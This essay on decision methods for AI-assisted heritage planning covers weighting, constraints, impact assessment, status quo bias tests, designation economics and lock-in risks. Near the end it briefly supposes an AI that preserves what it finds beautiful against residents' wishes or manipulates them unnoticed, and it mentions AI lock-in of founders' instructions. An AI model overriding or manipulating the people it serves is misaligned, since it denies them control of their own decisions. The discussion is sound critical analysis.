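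Chang replies that people sometimes do have to compare such goods, that few decisions resemble the free afternoon, and that two things can be comparable without sharing any one valuable property. Her first reply is strong when a council has one site and must use it for something. Anderson's last example still helps such a council, because asking what it owes the widow in the cottage and families in overcrowded flats may reveal promises and rights that comparing totals would miss.

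Economists often answer that people make these trade-offs whenever they choose. A council that turns down £2 million for its hall has acted as if the hall were worth at least £2 million. This is a fair description of what the council gave up, but it doesn't show that the council used an exchange rate. If the hall and the money were on a par, the council could reasonably have chosen either. Raz's spouse can likewise admit giving up a large sum and deny that the marriage has a price. But the economists are right that choosing one good still means giving up the other, even for someone who refuses to compare them.

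### Three plans for one site

Suppose a planner has three plans for the site of a market hall. An inspector scores each plan from 0 to 10 for the heritage it would preserve, and the council values each new home at £200,000.

| Plan | Cost | Homes | Heritage | Value of homes minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the site | £11m | 100 | 0 | £9m |
| Convert the hall into flats | £14m | 70 | 6 | £0 |
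| Restore the hall and build behind it | £10m | 20 | 9 | −£6m |

With a weighted sum, the council also puts a value on each heritage point. At £1 million a point, clearing the site scores 9, conversion 6 and restoration 3. At £1.8 million, conversion leads with 10.8, and at £3 million restoration leads with 21. The choice changes at £1.5 million and again at £2 million. A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise. If the inspector had given the conversion 5 points instead of 6, one of the other plans would score higher at every weight.

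Under a hard constraint, the planner rejects any plan below a heritage floor and picks the most profitable of the rest. With a floor of 5, it chooses conversion even if the inspector gives conversion only 5 points. But the planner gives no weight to heritage preserved above the floor, and a floor of 10 would rule out every plan.

With a strict priority, the planner compares plans on one criterion and uses the next only to break ties. If heritage comes first, restoration wins, and it would beat even a plan that scored 8.9 for heritage and provided a thousand homes. Finely graded scores make ties rare, so the lower criteria rarely matter. If the inspector recorded only whether the hall survived, conversion and restoration would tie, and conversion would win on homes.

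With a partial ranking, the planner discards a plan only when another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule would eliminate a more expensive conversion with fewer homes and less heritage, but none of the three plans here. The planner can narrow the choice if councillors agree on a range of weights. If they all value a heritage point at £1.6 million to £3 million, conversion beats clearing the site across that range. The planner then drops the clearance plan and asks the councillors to choose between the other two.

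| Method | Clear the site | Convert | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A point is worth under £1.5m | £1.5m to £2m | Over £2m |
| Hard constraint | No floor | Floor above 0, up to 6 | Floor above 6, up to 9 |
| Strict priority | Homes first | Survival of the hall first, then homes | Heritage score first |
| Partial ranking | Whole agreed range is below £1.5m | Whole range is between £1.5m and £2m | Whole range is above £2m |

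Every method can produce every plan, so a council that has chosen a method must still decide how much to protect the hall. The partial ranking shows when the council's stated values don't settle the matter, but a wide range of weights may leave people with hundreds of plans to sort through.

A designer also has to define "at least as good" carefully. The philosopher Hedden shows that replacing it with "not worse" can produce circular rankings when some things are on a par. For example, a hall and a garden at each of a town's two sites might be on a par, and remain so even if one of them is slightly improved.

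| Plan | North site | South site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Improved hall | Plain garden |
| 2 | Plain hall | Improved hall |
| 3 | Improved garden | Plain hall |
| 4 | Plain garden | Improved garden |

Plan 1 is better than plan 2 at the north site and not worse at the south site. By the same test, plan 2 beats plan 3, plan 3 beats plan 4, and plan 4 beats plan 1. A planner using this test would discard all four, because each plan loses to another.

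Successive decisions carry a similar risk. A town keeps its market hall when it could have had a concert hall that is on a par with it. A year later it swaps the market hall for a slightly worse concert hall, and later swaps that for a slightly worse market hall. It could defend each decision, but it ends up with a worse market hall than it started with. Broome argues that when the town chose its market hall over the first concert hall, it also rejected any worse concert hall. The town may change its mind, but then it has to disown its earlier choice. A planner can apply this only if it keeps a record of the plans the town has turned down.

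Chang suggests that when two options are on a par, people can commit to one and so create a reason to stay with it. That supports passing such cases to councillors, who can explain their commitment to voters and answer for it, instead of letting the software pick one at random.

### The price of a constraint

A floor for heritage contains no prices, but it still has a cost. Let B(x) be the measured benefit of a plan x, and H(x) the heritage it preserves. The planner maximises B(x) subject to H(x) ≥ H₀, where H₀ is the floor. The standard way to solve this is to write

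L = B(x) + μ(H(x) − H₀)

and find the point where a small change in x no longer changes L. There B′(x) + μH′(x) = 0, and so

μ = −B′(x) / H′(x)

B′(x) is the benefit of building slightly more, and −H′(x) is the heritage this would destroy. The multiplier μ is therefore the benefit the town gives up for the last unit of heritage it preserves.

Suppose a historic quarter covers 10 hectares, and building on x of them brings a benefit of £(20x − x²) million and leaves 10 − x units of heritage. Then μ, the marginal cost of keeping heritage, is £(20 − 2x) million per unit. A floor of 6 units allows building on 4 hectares, which makes μ £12 million per unit. Raising the floor to 6.1 would reduce the benefit from £64 million to £62.79 million, or by about £12 million per unit. A planner that had no floor but valued each unit of heritage at £12 million would choose the same plan.

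The multiplier is zero if the best plan already preserves more than the floor requires. Otherwise it depends on what else the town could do with the land. If building were worth twice as much in another town, the last unit preserved under the same floor would cost £24 million there. If heritage is interchangeable between the two towns, they could preserve more at the same total cost by lowering the floor in the expensive town and raising it in the cheaper one, but if it isn't, the difference in price isn't evidence of a mistake.

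Because there are only three plans, raising the floor increases the cost in steps. Raising it from 6 to 9 replaces conversion with restoration and adds £6 million to the cost. That is £2 million a point, the same figure at which the plan chosen by the weighted sum changed.

The multiplier measures what protection costs, and the town may value the heritage at far more. Councillors should still see the figure, because a floor that seemed modest when they set it can become very expensive as land prices rise. The figure would also help them apply the safe minimum standard, which requires protection unless the cost is unacceptably large.

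World Heritage sites have a constraint of this kind. UNESCO's guidance on "no-go" commitments (2022) lists mining, oil and gas extraction, and dams with large reservoirs as incompatible with World Heritage status. By October 2022, companies and industry associations had made more than 50 commitments to protect the sites. Members of the International Council on Mining and Metals, which account for about a third of the industry, have promised not to mine or prospect there. Because they don't prospect, they generally won't find out how much money the rule costs them. This keeps a large discovery from tempting them to break the rule, but it also means that nobody can check whether the rule is worth its cost.

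### Describing heritage without money

In the three-plan example, a single score stands for everything the hall means to the town. In *Economics and Culture* (2001), the economist David Throsby separates cultural value from economic value and divides cultural value into six kinds. Applying these to the hall shows what the conversion's score of 6 out of 10 hides.

| Kind of value | What it covers | Effect of converting the hall into flats |
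|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | Beauty, form and style | The outside survives and the interior doesn't |
| Spiritual | Religious meaning, or awe and insight | Little to lose |
| Social | Connection with other people and a shared identity | Most of it goes with the stalls |
| Historical | Connection with the past | Part of it survives |
| Symbolic | Meanings that the thing conveys | It survives if people still see the hall as the town's market |
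| Authenticity | Being the original | Only the old walls have it |

A councillor who cares about the market and one who cares about the façade can use this table to see why they disagree. But the kinds of value overlap. A copy of the hall, for example, would lack authenticity and much of its historical value for the same reason. The table works better as a checklist than as a formula, because a planner that averaged scores for all six kinds would count that loss twice and give equal weight to things nobody had compared.

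Officials use a non-monetary method called heritage impact assessment. In 2009, UNESCO removed Dresden's Elbe valley from the World Heritage List because of a new bridge. To help other places avoid this, the monuments body ICOMOS published *Guidance on heritage impact assessments for Cultural World Heritage Properties* (2011). By 2016, UNESCO had asked for more than a hundred such assessments. The partnership that manages Derwent Valley Mills, an English World Heritage Site, encourages councils to require one for any proposal of over ten homes or half a hectare.

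The 2011 guidance included a matrix with the value of the heritage along one side and the size of the change along the other. A moderate change to something of very high value counted as a large or very large impact, while the same change to something of low value counted as slight. The matrix gives grades rather than quantities, so a planner can't simply add them up. Suppose one plan has a single large impact and another has four slight ones. If a slight impact counts as 1, the first plan does less harm than the second when a large impact counts as 3, but more when it counts as 9. The guidance gives no basis for choosing between those numbers.

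Assessors can also disagree about the grades. Patiwael, Groote and Vanclay (2019), in *Improving heritage impact assessment*, analysed the guidance and interviewed nine practitioners and experts. Several complained that its nine-point scale, from major benefit to major harm, didn't clearly separate one grade from the next. For example, the guidance defined a minor change to a historic building's setting as a noticeable one and a moderate change as a significant one.

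Three teams assessed Liverpool Waters, a plan for large new buildings in the city's historic docks, and reached very different conclusions. The team working for English Heritage found that it would cause serious damage. The teams working for the developer and the city council, which largely favoured the scheme, found that its benefits outweighed any harm. Patiwael and colleagues attribute such differences partly to rival ideas of heritage. An assessor who thinks a site's value is fixed will see the towers as damage, while one who thinks each generation adds to it may see them as a new layer. But each team's conclusion also suited its client, so we can't separate honest disagreement from self-interest in this case. Patiwael and colleagues recommend using assessors from several disciplines and having their work peer reviewed. UNESCO put Liverpool on its danger list in 2012 and removed it from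 the World Heritage List in 2021.

UNESCO and its advisers replaced the 2011 guidance with *Guidance and toolkit for impact assessments in a World Heritage context* (Court, Jo and colleagues, 2022). According to Historic England's *UNESCO Guidance and Toolkit for Impact Assessments in a World Heritage Context* (2022), part of the new guidance responds to concerns that assessments lacked rigour and that assessors did not understand sites thoroughly enough. The guidance covers natural as well as cultural sites and explains how to fit the assessment into the environmental studies that national laws already require. Assessors start from the official statement of why the site is on the list and identify the features that give it that value. They then work out and evaluate how each part of the project would affect each feature. A summary table presents the results but doesn't replace the research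 behind them. ICOMOS's *New guidance set to help reduce impacts from development on World Heritage* adds that the process includes finding alternatives.

Under the new guidance, assessors also identify projects that are fundamentally incompatible with protecting the site's listed value, which has "primacy". This makes the method more like a hard constraint and leaves less room to argue, as Liverpool's council did, that regeneration outweighs the harm. Two teams could still disagree about whether a tower is incompatible with protecting a dock's listed value.

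### Structured models of values

All these methods need someone to say what matters about a place. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems usually get this information in a form that leaves too much out. A preference records that a resident ranks the hall above flats, but not whether she values the market, dislikes newcomers or is copying her neighbours. A written principle, such as "respect our heritage", gives a reason but is so vague that an AI system can interpret it differently in each new case.

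Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would restrict what counts as a value without dictating which values people hold. They describe four kinds of restriction. A designer could accept only reasons that are part of living well, which excludes mere means such as getting rich. A designer could also require that a value or norm come from a real practice or situation, that it prove useful from many points of view, or that it improve on an earlier one. An improvement might correct an omission or explain when each of two conflicting values should prevail. For example, respect for a listener can explain when honesty should come before tact.

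Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman introduced in 2024. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing, and turns their answers into descriptions of values. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. An algorithm combines these judgments into a graph and identifies the values that participants consider wisest.

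In a council's version, one resident might consider whether pensioners have somewhere to meet without spending money, and another whether people can still see where their grandparents worked. The council could learn from these answers, but not from a sum of money, what could make up for losing the hall.

So far, the evidence mainly concerns whether people accept the method. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for a subject like abortion, but it doesn't show that an AI system guided by the graph would make better decisions. The method only identifies values, and turning them into answers or plans is a separate step. Edelman and colleagues report no test on land, buildings or budgets. They call thick models "still mostly theoretical", and list as an open question whether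 values gathered this way can reliably guide an agent's behaviour.

The restrictions may also remove things that people care about. In the abortion interviews, some participants first wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible, and on reflection named considerations such as access to trusted mentors. Those considerations may be what they valued all along. But a parishioner who thinks her church stands on holy ground might not accept "a quiet place for reflection" as a description of what she values, and a planner that used it could treat a meditation room in the new flats as a replacement for the church. Interviewers could reduce this risk by asking people whether they would accept a proposed substitute before the planner relies on the description.

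Better descriptions also don't settle how to weigh the values. The graph can rank two values only if participants largely agree about which is wiser in the case at hand. If they are evenly split between the pensioners' meeting place and homes for families in overcrowded flats, the council understands both claims better but still has to choose between them.

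## Keeping protection open to revision

A council that protects its market hall over building new homes will probably face the same choice again, when rents rise, the roof fails or the people who campaigned for the hall move away. By then, officials may defend the protection only because they are used to it. A planner needs a way to tell this status quo bias from a good reason to keep the hall, and rules for changing the decision when that reason no longer holds.

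### Testing for status quo bias

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred their current service, and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group received. In the second group, 58.3 per cent preferred their current service, and 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable one. Some customers may have preferred their current service because they had bought equipment to suit it, but the similar results in both groups suggest that many chose it because it was familiar.

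Planners can check for this bias with Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, which involves considering a change in the opposite direction. Suppose a listed market hall must keep 60 per cent of its floor for stalls, and the owner wants to reduce this to 50 per cent.

1. Identify the quantity that the proposal would change. Here it is the share of the floor kept for stalls.
2. Ask whether the proposed change would be bad overall. Officials say that it would, because traders would have to leave.
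3. Ask about the opposite change. Officials say that 70 per cent would also be bad, because the hall would earn too little from its cafés to pay for repairs.
4. Ask why the present figure is better than those on either side. If officials can't explain this, they probably have a status quo bias.

The reasoning is that a quantity with many possible values has few local optima (points where a small change in either direction makes things worse), so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one. The officials pass the test if 60 per cent is just enough space for the existing traders, but fail it if someone chose the figure in 1974 for a market twice the size and nobody has reconsidered it since.

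Bostrom and Ord accept other explanations too, including the burden of changing and the risk that a change will go badly. They point out that a one-off burden may be worth bearing for a permanent benefit, as with a new school timetable. Risk counts against a change only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains when each is weighted by its likelihood.

The reversal test needs a quantity that can go up or down, so a planner can't apply it directly to demolition. A council might instead ask whether it would build the hall today on an empty site, but Sass's cathedral example suggests that people can reasonably answer no and still want to keep the one they have. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook one way to meet its burden of proof. Planners can still apply the test to the number of buildings a council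 protects. If officials with 400 listed buildings think that both 390 and 410 would be worse, they should be able to say why.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant for people who oppose a change because of its risks or the disruption it would cause. In their example, a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people offset it with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. When the poison later disappears, hardly anyone would want to add more of it to keep intelligence at the old level. This suggests that the therapy would have been worth having without the poison. The same steps work for the market hall. Suppose officials refuse to open the hall's empty gallery to ten more stalls because they think 40 is the right number.

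1. Imagine an event that changes the number. A flood closes part of the ground floor, leaving 30 stalls.
2. Ask whether to offset it. The council puts in a removable staircase and lets ten traders use the gallery, which brings the total back to 40.
3. Imagine that the event ends. The ground floor dries out, and the total will rise to 50 unless the council closes the gallery.
4. Ask whether to close it. If officials would leave it open, they have a strong reason to open it now, without waiting for a flood.

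This works only if the council can remove the staircase and leave the hall as it was. Suppose the council had cut through the hall's original floor to put in a permanent staircase. Closing the gallery after the flood would not bring back the floor, so officials could consistently keep the gallery open after the flood and still refuse to cut the floor today. The double reversal test is therefore unreliable whenever the first step destroys something that the last step can't restore. The council should also count the price of the staircase separately, since it will already have paid for the staircase by the last step.

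### When favouring the existing thing is rational

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that some preferences for the existing state can pass the reversal test if Cohen is right that existing valuable things are worth keeping. A defender of the hall can say that a change in either direction would damage such a thing. This is the kind of reason Bostrom and Ord ask for, though Nebel calls it only a partial rescue because other reasons may outweigh it.

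The reason applies only to valuable things, and many existing arrangements don't involve one. In another of Nebel's examples, a genie offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost or danger. Many people would see no reason to stay on the left merely because Britain drives there now. The rule about 60 per cent of the floor is more like this example than like Cohen's statue. Nobody cherishes the percentage itself, though people may cherish the hall, so a planner should ask what would be lost if the percentage changed.

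*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog essay, objects that Cohen's principle is status quo bias turned into a theory. If so, the principle can't excuse the bias. Nebel tries to show what follows from the principle, not to prove it. But people who reject the principle can still pass the test by pointing to the hall's history or to the traders who would suffer.

Even if Cohen is right, the test catches preferences without such a reason. It doesn't measure how strong a good reason is. Nebel warns that people may give Cohen's principle too much weight and use it as a rationalisation, and he thinks injustice and harm usually matter more than keeping valuable things. If an old guild reserves the hall's stalls for men, for instance, the hall's value is no reason to keep that rule.

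### Who chooses what to protect

A reason to protect something can be sound and still come from a narrow group of people. In her 2006 book *Uses of Heritage*, the archaeologist Laurajane Smith criticises the "authorised heritage discourse", her term for how experts and state agencies talk about heritage. People who talk this way favour old, grand and beautiful things, treat value as a property of the object, and leave experts to identify it. Smith thinks heritage is something people do, such as remembering together or passing on stories, and that places matter because they help people do it. One of her examples is a group of Waanyi women in northern Australia, for whom fishing and telling stories on their own land was heritage.

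Smith's criticism also applies to AI models that learn from official registers and experts' writing. GPT-4o's low scores for Sweden's wooden buildings may be an example. Replacing experts with residents would still leave gaps, because residents may not know that a plain house has a medieval frame. A planner can ask historians what is there and ask the people who use the place how they use it.

In *Placed*, Switzer (2023) gives Cohen's ideas a decolonial reading, which starts from people's resistance to colonial rule and its effects. Cohen thought people should accept some things as given. Switzer considers place the most basic of these. By place she means a particular locality along with its people, other species, memories and obligations.

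Switzer's main historical case is Tlaxcala, in Mexico, where European demand for a red dye called cochineal led people to plant cactus across the province. In 1553, the Nahua lords on the town council complained that in eight or nine years food had become expensive and growers had neglected their maize and their social duties. Switzer takes this as evidence that a colonial money economy broke people's connection with the land that fed them. But the lords had an interest in the matter, since they also complained that commoners had grown rich and arrogant. The growers may have seen the crop differently. Switzer has stronger evidence from Spain's policy of moving people into new towns, since many of them went back to their ancestral homes.

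Switzer's reading changes whom a planner has to consult. Suppose a colonial government cleared a village in 1900 and built a fort there. Cohen's principle gives a reason to keep the fort, because the fort exists and the village doesn't. On Switzer's view, the villagers' descendants may still have a claim to the place through shared memory, and duties to ancestors and land can justify changing what colonial rule put there. She offers no general rule for when place should outweigh other values, so her account doesn't settle what to do if the fort's present neighbours have also lived there for generations.

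Cornelius Holtorf, another archaeologist, questions whether every loss of heritage is a harm. In a 2015 article he argued that conservationists are loss-averse, meaning they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They treat heritage as a fixed stock that can only shrink, although people keep creating more of it. A loss can also become part of a place's story. For example, UNESCO made Afghanistan's Bamiyan valley a World Heritage Site in 2003, two years after the Taliban blew up its giant Buddhas, and the empty niches have become a monument to the destruction.

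The niches don't make up for the Buddhas, which are irreplaceable in Matthes's sense. Holtorf's point is stronger when a town loses one of many similar halls. A planner that records every demolition as a loss, but never records what people come to value in the new buildings, will report a decline in heritage no matter how well the town manages its buildings.

### What designation does to building and prices

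New York City designated its first historic district, Brooklyn Heights, in 1965, and has since protected about 120 more neighbourhoods or parts of neighbourhoods. Because the city protected them at different times, Been, Ellen and colleagues (2016), in *Preserving history or restricting development*, could compare property sales from 1974 to 2009 before and after designation, inside and outside the districts. Designation modestly reduced new construction inside the districts. It raised prices just outside them, but raised prices inside them only in boroughs other than Manhattan. The likely reason for the difference is that land in Manhattan is so valuable that owners there give up more when they lose the right to build.

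English councils have designated conservation areas since 1967, and by 2011 England had about 9,800. Designation gives councils more control over demolition and small alterations. In *Game of zones*, Ahlfeldt, Möller and colleagues (2017) asked whether councils draw the boundaries to suit local homeowners. In their model, protecting a street benefits the whole neighbourhood by making the future of its historic character more certain, but the restrictions apply only to that street. The model places the oldest streets in the centre, so each additional street protected adds less benefit. The following figures are invented to illustrate the model in a neighbourhood of five equal streets.

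| Street protected | Gain to every house in the neighbourhood | Cost to each house on that street | Net effect on that street |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £5,000 | £3,000 | £2,000 |
| Second | £4,000 | £3,000 | £1,000 |
| Third | £3,000 | £3,000 | £0 |
| Fourth | £2,000 | £3,000 | −£1,000 |
| Fifth | £1,000 | £3,000 | −£2,000 |

A council that never wants to leave a street's owners worse off will stop after protecting the third street. House prices on that street should then stay the same, while prices elsewhere in the neighbourhood rise. If the council had protected more streets, prices on the last one would have fallen.

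Ahlfeldt and colleagues tested this with a million house sales from 1995 to 2010, a period in which councils designated 915 of the roughly 8,000 areas in the data. After allowing for price trends that had begun before designation, they detected no price effect inside the new areas, but prices just outside rose. The rise outside suggests that designation had real benefits, and that its costs roughly cancelled them out for owners inside. The protected area tended to expand where the share of residents with degrees had grown, which fits the idea that councils respond to residents' taste for historic character.

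Protecting a street also affects people who don't own homes on it. In the invented neighbourhood, protecting the fourth street would cost its owners £1,000 a house but bring £2,000 to every house on the other four. The neighbourhood as a whole would gain, but England has no system for the winners to compensate the losers. However, protection may be too extensive for people who would have lived in the homes it stops developers from building. Ahlfeldt (2017) concludes in LSE Business Review that the system in effect delegates the decision to local homeowners and ignores the costs and benefits to everyone else.

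A planner that learned from house prices would repeat this mistake. It would also count the rise in prices just outside a conservation area as a pure benefit, although tenants there may pay higher rents for a view of old houses that they don't care about. To calculate the full cost, it would need to estimate how many homes the restrictions prevented and how that affected rents across the city.

### Rules for changing a decision

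Six kinds of rule can keep protection open to revision. People with an interest in the outcome can game all of them.

| Rule | What the planner does | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Graded listing | Allows more changes to buildings in lower grades | Campaigners seek the top grade for everything, and owners seek the lowest |
| Review dates | Reconsiders protection on a set date, using new evidence | An owner neglects repairs, then calls the building a ruin |
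| A changing burden of proof | Makes developers justify demolition until historians have studied the building, and then makes its defenders justify keeping it | An owner keeps historians out until the burden shifts |
| Adaptive reuse | Looks for a new use before it considers demolition | A developer keeps the front wall and calls the result preservation |
| Recording before removal | Commissions scans, drawings and interviews before any demolition | A developer offers a scan as if it made up for the loss |
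| Appeals | Stops and refers the case to a person when someone affected objects | Organised groups send hundreds of copied objections |

Grades help planners only if they distinguish more important buildings from less important ones. England has three grades, and more than 90% of its listed buildings are in the lowest, so planners can seldom use the grade to decide which of two ordinary listed buildings matters more.

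Each review of a building's protection is another chance to approve demolition by mistake. Suppose each review has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving demolition. Over ten reviews, the chance of losing the building is 65 per cent. If two reviews in a row must approve demolition, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, provided that a mistake in one review doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. A planner can also remove the owner's incentive to neglect the building by judging it on its condition at the last review and charging the owner for any decay since then.

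Frequent reviews can wear protection away even when each decision seems reasonable. Cohen, quoted by Switzer, worries that people who accept one artificial change become less sensitive to the next, and concludes that they should draw the line more strictly than they currently think best. A less restrictive precaution is to compare each proposal with the building as first listed, as well as with its present state. A tenth small alteration would then have to be acceptable together with the previous nine.

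The burden of proof can also change as a building gets older. English officials don't normally list buildings less than thirty years old, partly because it takes time to see which ones last. But this gives an owner a reason to demolish a 28-year-old building quickly if people have begun to admire it. A planner could place a short hold on demolition as the building nears thirty.

Planners need a record of what people value about a building to judge proposals for its adaptive reuse. If people value a working market, for example, putting flats behind its old façade would not save it. A planner could require the developer to show which of the recorded reasons for protection the new use satisfies.

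Recording a building preserves information and costs little compared with most building projects, so it is worth doing even when demolition is right. But it can make demolition easier to approve. Under England's 2012 planning framework, councils were therefore not supposed to consider the ability to make a record when deciding whether to permit a loss. A planner can follow this by choosing between the plans before ordering the record.

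When protection is appealed, an AI planner should group copied objections and assess the reasons they give, since AI makes it easy to send thousands of letters. Most responses would still come from people who already live nearby, so the council could also survey a random sample of people on its housing waiting list, who might lose from protection.

### One judgement in many places

These rules assume that different reviewers will make different mistakes, which may not be true if many places use the same few AI models. Suppose 300 councils each have one of the last timber chapels of a certain type. If each council has its own officer with an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly dismissing the chapel, the country will lose 30 chapels on average and will almost certainly keep most of them. If all 300 councils use the same model, and it has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging the whole type,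 the average loss is still 30, but there is a 10 per cent chance of losing every chapel. A second review by the same model offers little protection, because the model will probably repeat its mistake.

The mistake can also become harder to notice. Once most of the chapels are gone, fewer people will know them, registers will contain fewer examples, and later models will have less evidence that anyone valued them. Councils could reduce the risk by using models from different developers and by having people check a random sample of the buildings that a model rates as unimportant. But different models may share training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who judged separately.

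William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a similar argument about civilisation as a whole. He uses the term persistent path-dependence for effects of present choices that might never fade. He argues that advanced AI could weaken the forces that have led later generations to undo most of what earlier ones decided. Founders die and their successors reinterpret the rules, but an AI system could keep an exact copy of its original instructions and enforce them indefinitely, which would be a form of lock-in even if the founders had meant well.

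One remedy Forethought discusses is to make major commitments explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless people renew them. For heritage, a lapse can cause permanent loss. If the law protecting the chapels expired at midnight, owners could demolish them in the morning. A safer rule would end the planner's authority to decide but keep a short ban on irreversible action until the council votes again. The ban needs its own deadline, or councillors could protect the chapels indefinitely by failing to meet.

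### Conservative aims for AI

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed a broader conservatism. They worry that AI designed to satisfy everyone's preferences with as little friction as possible would remove the limits, duties and disagreements that give people's lives much of their meaning. They compare the process to a child challenging one house rule after another. Each rule may be hard to defend by itself, but the family can lose the order that the rules created together. These researchers want AI to help communities maintain their institutions and argue out their differences. The AI would have publicly stated responsibilities instead of a single goal, and people could veto and undo its actions.

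Critics object that nobody has shown how to reach this future. Communities that use AI to discard their old rules may become richer and take over from those that don't, and any authority strong enough to stop this would itself be a drastic change. The conservatives reply that they are first trying to work out which future is worth aiming for. Critics also say that the conservatives misdescribe the alternative. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, for instance, would have AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, but only where those wishes agree, so it doesn't require every disagreement to disappear.

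The comparison with house rules gives a good reason to consider the combined effect of many small changes, as with the tenth alteration to a listed building. Its further weakness is that it could equally justify keeping a bad rule because it belongs to a valued tradition, such as the guild's ban on women traders. A planner can consider how rules work together and still assess what each one does.

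The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, proposes that superintelligent systems should be humble enough to take seriously that those who disagree may be right, cautious enough to test a change in small steps, and multilateral, meaning that they seek others' support before acting. His main argument concerns decisions that one agent can carry out alone. Even if 99 agents in 100 think an action would be a mistake, the one that disagrees can go ahead. If 100 planners could each demolish the same chapel, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to, there would be a 63 per cent chance of losing it. Giving many models power over the same chapel therefore increases the risk of losing it, unless several of them have to agree, whereas using different models in different towns reduces the risk of losing every chapel.

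Schwitzgebel cites Edmund Burke as a precedent. Burke argued in response to the French Revolution that existing institutions, though imperfect, had stood the test of time. Radical change has effects that no one can foresee, and Schwitzgebel thinks even a superintelligent system couldn't foresee them if it had to predict what other such systems would do. Burke's argument is weaker when an institution survived because the people it harmed had no power to change it.

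His other precedent is Daoism, which he interprets as valuing the patterns of the world and letting things be. He imagines an AI that views people as a nature lover views wild animals. A reader, Jared Harris, objected that such an AI might preserve what it found beautiful against people's wishes, or manipulate them without their noticing, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. A planner that admired an old fishing village in this way might block a harbour that the residents had voted for.
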